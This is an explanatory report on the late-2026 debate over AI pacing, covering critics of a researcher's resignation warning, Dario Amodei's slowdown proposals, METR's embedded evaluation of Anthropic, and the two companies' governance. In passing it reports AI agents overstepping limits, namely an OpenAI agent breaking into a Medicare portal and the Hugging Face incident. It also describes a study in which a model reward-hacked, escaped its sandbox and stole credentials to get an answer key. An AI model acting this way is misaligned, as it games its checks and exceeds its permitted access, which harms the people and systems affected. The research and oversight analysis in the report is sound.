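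The philosopher Émile Torres has a longer-standing objection. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it share the same family of futurist beliefs. They wrote that pursuing superintelligence harms people now, and that developers should build tools for defined purposes, which others can test properly. Torres's November complaint about the coverage of Coxon follows from this view.

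In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), Zack Korman argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prompt disclosure would have helped whether or not superintelligence is near.

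In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from such harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading, not how editors and legislators divide their limited time. A month of stories about Coxon could still crowd out stories about an insecure health portal, even if readers care about both.

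### Can a warning do harm?

Cantrill begins his essay by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. In the week before final exams, he and some friends went into a packed computer room and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When the students admitted they had made it up, some people refused to believe them.

He concludes that the public has to trust experts, and that fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows it. He restates Hubinger's figure as a greater than one in ten chance that a newborn will die because of AI before reaching middle school. When people asked how this could happen, Coxon mentioned "hacking critical infrastructure" and "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating. Cantrill notes that he is not an expert in either, and wants evidence as extraordinary as the claim.

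The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Cantrill knew his warning was false, whereas Hubinger and his colleagues appear to believe theirs. An expert who sees a danger can also do harm by keeping quiet until the evidence is complete. But sincerity does not excuse carelessness, and if Hubinger's original post had included his later clarification about existing models, it would have frightened fewer people about the chatbots on their phones without weakening his warning.

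Marcus thinks talk of doom has done a different kind of harm by helping to concentrate power in the hands of the leading companies. Like Serazio, he also thinks it has brought them more money.

### Coxon's lack of a remedy

Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted Coxon to give people something to act on, such as projects that companies should shut down, leaders who should resign, a proposed law, a better way to research new models, or messages that showed leaders ignoring a warning. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy".

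Forlini calls the issue incredibly serious and does not reject Coxon's warning. She credits him with making it easier for other researchers to speak, perhaps partly because his lack of detail set a low bar for them. She disagrees with critics who think he did more harm than good.

OpenAI and METR had already documented the Hugging Face attack, which partly answers the request for evidence. Regulators could investigate at least one serious failure without Coxon's screenshots. He also went further on television than in his posts. Even a hostile account, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* (2026), reports that he wanted domestic and international regulation and slower development. These goals are too general for a legislator to introduce as a bill.

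Forlini's criticism is about how useful Coxon's warning was. The danger could be real whether or not Coxon had a remedy, since a researcher may know that a system is unsafe without knowing how to write a law about it.

### A position between alarm and dismissal

Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in an essay on 10 November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of change will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. It compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

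The new essay charts views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second, as are some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing AI's progress is the main way to stay safe. People who defend existing professions and rules tend to take the obstacles more seriously than the technology. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

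For example, an executive might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

They apply the same thinking to danger. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on aligning those models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected defence, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover, for instance through secure software, tested backups and early detection of disease.

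The critics differ over what to do as well as over the risk:

| Critic | Rejects | Accepts | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Extinction by 2030 | AI will cost lives | Outside regulation |
| Newport | That these companies can build superintelligence | More damage from hacking | An end to one kind of agent |
| Pinker | Most extinction scenarios | AI has real dangers | Safeguards such as legal liability |
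| Benthall | "AI" as the name of a hazard | Viruses and war may threaten humanity | AI regulation and stronger public health |
| Hamiel | Extinction soon | People might lose power to AI | Detailed scenarios |
| Cantrill | Percentages without evidence | AI is important | Restraint from experts |
| Forlini | Vague warnings | The issue is serious | Specifics that regulators can use |
| Kapoor and colleagues | That superintelligence would sweep every obstacle aside | AI will transform society | Resilience and reformed institutions |

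Resilience is useful whoever is right about superintelligence. Better disease detection would help against an epidemic, whether it was natural or started by a terrorist or a rogue AI. It would also limit disasters short of extinction, which most of these critics consider more likely.

But recovery depends on people having time to respond. Agents can find a new way to attack within hours, while a hospital or government department may need years to replace its software. Recovery also assumes that people are still in charge afterwards, and Coxon fears they might not be. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that an AI trying to take over would face obstacles too, since it would need factories, electricity and the cooperation of many people. Those obstacles would protect people only if companies and governments did not remove them first for convenience or profit.

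## What slowdown did Dario Amodei propose in reply?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He set out a three-step plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. On 30 November he published a second part, in which he proposed principles for a federal law and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

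### Two reasons for slowing down

In the September essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He thinks refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Over the summer he concluded that spending on safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that the safety work could keep up.

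One reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

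For comparison, the NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Amodei was therefore imagining an event more than ten times as costly, between March and September 2027. Such an event would fall far short of human extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

### What would companies do with the extra time?

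In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

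He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment fails. If a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels of capability", and they used it well, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wanted to use the technology.

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, gives an example of such research, an Anthropic study in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. By the end of training, the model was cheating in 40% of its attempts, and it cheated more than 5% of the time in 78% of the environments. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Researchers could not have observed this behaviour in a 2023 chatbot, which supports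 Amodei's view that time is worth more now.

A year or two may not be enough. Amodei also wrote that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside a model, though he thought a focused effort could greatly improve this understanding in that time. A year of experiments might show in detail how training goes wrong without producing a method that works on a superintelligence.

### The three steps

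Amodei's plan has three parts, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company gives a team of outside inspectors ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
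3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, and it asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The rest of the plan was a request. The possible global agreements ranged from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, according to Vonk, and Amodei considered the strongest version unlikely.

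Amodei put evaluators first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He promised the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and a contractual right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

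Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to "flattening the curve" of an epidemic, because companies would speed up or slow down depending on how well safety and society were keeping up. He prefers it to a pause because he fears development would resume in worse conditions afterward. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Amodei's September plan had this weakness, since it proposed limits on progress in principle and the first concrete number came eleven weeks later.

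### Why competition law matters

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American competition law, beginning with the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to release weaker models or train less often, a court might treat this like an agreement between manufacturers to limit production.

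Good intentions would not necessarily protect them. In 1978, a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence. A 1969 case is an even closer match. The Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. That agreement was bad for the public, but it shows why the authorities distrust competitors who agree to slow a technology down.

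Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk than others. Companies can usually share safety research or help write a testing standard. They can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The safest way to limit training is a law that binds every company, because each firm can obey it without making an agreement with the others.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also let the leading companies coordinate on prices or customers. But that risk is a better reason to make the exemption narrow and have the government supervise it than to leave each company to slow down alone.

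### Did Amodei plan the essay before Coxon resigned?

Most of the ideas in the essay predate the resignation. Anthropic published its warning about recursive self-improvement in June. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse in time. Amodei already wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he signed the staff letter on pacing.

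Anthropic had also begun to let evaluators work at the company. Staff from METR, the institute that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, started there on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Coxon's thread cannot have caused this, because he posted it almost four weeks later.

Amodei probably finished the final text after Coxon resigned. It links to an Anthropic report on misuse of its models, and the report's file is dated 10 September. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the report in that week's "frenzy of headlines". paddo describes a coordinated launch, with four chief executives speaking in one news cycle. That takes preparation, but four days could be enough.

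None of this shows when the first draft was written. The best-supported conclusion is that Amodei had decided on the policy before September, and that Coxon may have affected when he published it and certainly affected how many people paid attention.

### How far did he agree with Coxon?

| Question | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | A race to self-improving superintelligence that people may not be able to control | Self-improvement that outruns safety work, and misaligned agents like those in the Hugging Face incident |
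| What is the remedy? | Pacing agreements between American companies, and possibly stronger measures to prevent a global race | Embedded evaluators, shared limits in democracies and talks with authoritarian states |
| Who should decide? | Not a private company | Anthropic for itself at first, with governments setting rules for every frontier company |
| Should work on capabilities stop? | Perhaps, for a time | No, but it should go more slowly |

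The CNN remark fairly describes Coxon's and Amodei's views on the danger. Both blamed competition as well as the technology. Coxon had told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

Coxon and Amodei also agreed on more of the remedy than the remark about a ban in Coxon's thread suggests. In interviews, Coxon suggested a smaller first step, an agreement not to speed up recursive self-improvement. That would fit within the democratic coordination Amodei proposed.

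Coxon and Amodei disagreed mainly about who may take the risk. paddo points out that Coxon objected to a private company starting the final stretch before superintelligence, while Amodei's plan has Anthropic choosing its own pace and inviting evaluators to watch. paddo leaves out Amodei's request for binding rules, but Anthropic does keep the decision until a government acts.

Amodei later answered the charge of gambling less directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers can change the odds through their choices, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Coxon could agree and still object. A company that reduced a risk from 10% to 2% would have done something valuable, but it would still have accepted a 2% risk on everyone else's behalf.

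### How other company heads responded

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Their approval suggested that rivals might cooperate, but it did not oblige either company to train a model more slowly. At the end of September, the companies that signed the White House Accord also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

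Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, was more suspicious and asked in the first reply under Amodei's post whether the evaluators would be political operatives. A claim that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called Coxon's thread "outlandish" also circulated that week, but paddo could not find an original source for it.

The technology newsletter Stratechery objected to controlling AI in this way at all. Reece (2026) quotes its view that a national or global regulatory regime "on intelligence" is so unpleasant that it would be better to take the risk, because "living freely counts for an awful lot as well". Reece was not sure he agreed. The argument depends on who bears the risk. A person may choose liberty over safety for themselves, but a superintelligence that escaped control would also affect people who would have chosen safety.

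### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be in charge. Karpf argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, and that the company would revise the proposals if they hindered it. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead in November.

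Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when he told critics that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or less capable models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to keep start-ups out, but a weaker answer to Karpf, who is also thinking of rivals the size of OpenAI, which might have to make bigger changes under the same rules.

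Karpf also criticizes Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose severe penalties. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement is more like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid enormous losses.

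The Enron comparison is inexact, because Enron paid Andersen large fees for auditing and consulting, while METR says it took no payment from Anthropic. But the prospect of a well-paid job can influence an evaluator even without a fee. Amodei agrees with Karpf that the state should require evaluation, and his November proposals would make it a legal duty. They disagree about how useful voluntary evaluation is until then.

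Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is worth very little as a check because it has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the independence rules for accountants.

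### What the evaluators found

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

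METR published its main findings on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

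The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the details:

| Measurement | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

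The team suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate:

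1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

This supports Amodei's first reason more strongly than the companies' own published figures do, because outsiders examined data that the public cannot see. But it applies mostly to tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

The public also has to take much of it on trust. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions.

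METR's check of one Anthropic claim shows what an evaluator can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

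The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as one sign of a "highly capable" model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

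These findings partly answer Gyges's criticism, because METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic and that a captured evaluator would have had reason to soften. But they also confirm the complaint about authority, since Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence others could check, and METR could not order it to act on the results.

### What Part 2 proposed

Amodei's November essay moved from voluntary steps towards legislation. Amodei wants a law on frontier AI with five elements:

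- **Risk assessment requirements.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models, as some state laws already require for commercial releases.
- **Testing and auditing.** Companies would have to test their models and submit to audits.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit outside inspectors with employee-like access.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
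- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also address the overall rate at which capabilities advance.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei argued a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden much more state law than this. Amodei also wrote that a company that obeyed the new rules should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

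Amodei still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not. That promise is stronger than anything in the September essay's three steps, but he gave no test for it, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether its belief had changed.

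### How the speed limit would work

Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei said the 14-day period might get longer.

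Research would not stop during the wait, because staff could go on using the previous model. The real delay therefore depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes the work *s* times as fast as the old model did, a wait of *W* days costs:

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| New model's research speed | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old model's | 2.8 days | 18 days |
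| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and more effect if self-improvement accelerates. It also limits how quickly models could build their successors. Even if each did so instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences the next one.

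Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerously powerful AI. Six of the voluntary 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary limit is therefore much too short by Amodei's own standard, although he did call it a "first small step".

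A law would also need to define its terms carefully. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A company might use a new model to write safety software that also makes its training more efficient, or decide that a slightly better model does not advance the frontier. An embedded evaluator could catch some of this, but only with access to records of what staff asked the model to do.

### Mowshowitz on the race to the top

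Zvi Mowshowitz supported Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but not the strategy behind them. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. For example, he says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

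Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

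Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the strategy works less well, though still to some extent, for a company that isn't in the lead. He defends Anthropic's record by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. Past sacrifices are some evidence of good faith, but they cannot show that Anthropic's methods would work on a superintelligence, and Mowshowitz's objection depends mostly on whether they would.

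### Did anything slow down?

Anthropic did not slow its public releases in the two months after the September essay. It launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gap between releases fell from twelve weeks to ten. Version numbers don't measure progress, but Fable 5.2 also set November's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

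Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security were not good enough by then. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. It was meant mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Staff reassigned to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in the company's internal systems. The count does not measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests the time was useful. Six days before the announcement, Axios had reported that many employees thought the strongest models were unsafe to release, so pressure from staff may also have contributed.

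Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports. The delay is a real disadvantage for Anthropic, but it is short, and it slows frontier AI development only if rivals don't use the time to move ahead. OpenAI had already started training its own more powerful model in August.

METR's findings cannot show whether Anthropic changed course after Amodei's September essay, because METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period before it, and most of that year came before the essay. METR's team also finished work on 29 October, before the postponed training had been due to start, and a model that starts pretraining in January will not appear in public test scores until some time in 2027. Some coverage nevertheless treated the findings as proof that Anthropic was ignoring its own advice. ABC News' *Anthropic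 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled pace with Amodei's appeal, which is fair as a description of the company's position.

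## What changed in how OpenAI and Anthropic are governed and owned?

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic already answered to a trust and OpenAI to a non-profit foundation, each with the power to force its company to slow down. The main changes over the next three months gave more power to others. Anthropic gave its founders a majority in most shareholder votes, under a plan it had begun before the thread. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

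### Who owns and controls Anthropic?

On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. It sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
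| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on matters put to shareholders generally | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' voting majority comes from a single Class F share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The seven founders own only roughly 10% of the company's shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. If each founder gives away 80% of that stake, as they have pledged,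 they will together own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes.

A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four people can control it at present, and two could if only three founders were left. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

The trust is a separate source of power. It could at first elect one of five directors, and this grew in stages to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October, one of the five trustee seats was empty and the others were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist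 Christopher Stubbs. None of the four built a reputation in AI safety research, and Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Did the trust have a working majority?

The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but that autumn its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as of 7 October. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

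If the board had split along those lines over a pause, the vote would have been three to three. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei could therefore have defeated the trust's directors even though they were nominally a majority of the board.

The trustees could have ended this weakness by filling the seat. They left it open for at least four months, which suggests that they did not expect a close vote against Amodei, though it does not show that they would have sided with him in such a vote.

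### What could each group do in a dispute over pausing?

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to stop training a model and its executives want to continue. The trustees cannot give the order themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to work through the board:

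1. The trustees advise the directors to order a pause.
2. If their own directors refuse, the trustees replace them.
3. The new majority orders the executives to stop.
4. If the chief executive disobeys, the board dismisses him.

This could take weeks, and a training run might finish first. The trustees also need to know about an action before they can object to it. Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but loops does not list starting a training run among them.

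The founders' 50.1% would not let them block the pause directly. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors manage the company, and shareholders mostly vote to elect directors and on major changes such as mergers. The founders' votes decide who fills the minority of board seats that the trust does not fill. The founders have more influence over day-to-day decisions as executives than as shareholders.

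Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, employees hold the deciding vote when the founders and trustees disagree. That could restrain founders who wanted to continue the AI race, because they would have to persuade employees, many of whom share Coxon's fears. But employees also own shares whose value may depend on continuing the race, so they might side with the founders.

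If Anthropic's founders wanted a pause and public shareholders did not, the shareholders could do little except sell their shares or sue. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A court would probably accept an informed and honest decision either to pause or to continue as a reasonable balance.

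Public shareholders gain influence only when the founders disagree among themselves. If no majority of founders can agree, the Class F share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 60% of Class A votes go to a candidate for the board who opposes a pause. The candidate then receives:

0.6 × 49.9% + 0.6 × 50.1% = 60%

So a split among the founders over safety would hand the decision to investors, at least for the seats the trust does not control.

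### What did Anthropic tell investors about the danger?

Anthropic warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes. Mowshowitz found the discussion of these risks brief and understated. He thought Anthropic treated most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The brevity is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies describe risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who lose money. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, so Anthropic's lawyers had little reason to discuss it at length.

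According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow its development unless the whole industry did. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

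The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks the process is dangerous but that any company would lose too much by giving it up alone. Anthropic makes the same argument for staying in the race. But the share sale gives the argument new supporters, since people who buy shares because of this plan stand to lose money if a law delays it.

Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so the leases alone equal more than six years of revenue. If Anthropic paused training, it could use the chips to serve customers, but commitments this large make sense only if demand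 grows enormously, and better models are the main way to increase it.

Anthropic could still afford a short delay. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. Five weeks after the filing, it announced its training delay without waiting for its rivals, which was more than Mowshowitz had expected based on the filing. The founders' voting control would protect such a decision from a shareholder revolt, but the share price could still fall, which matters to staff paid partly in shares.

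### Who could order OpenAI to slow down?

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose a restructuring. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general published, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

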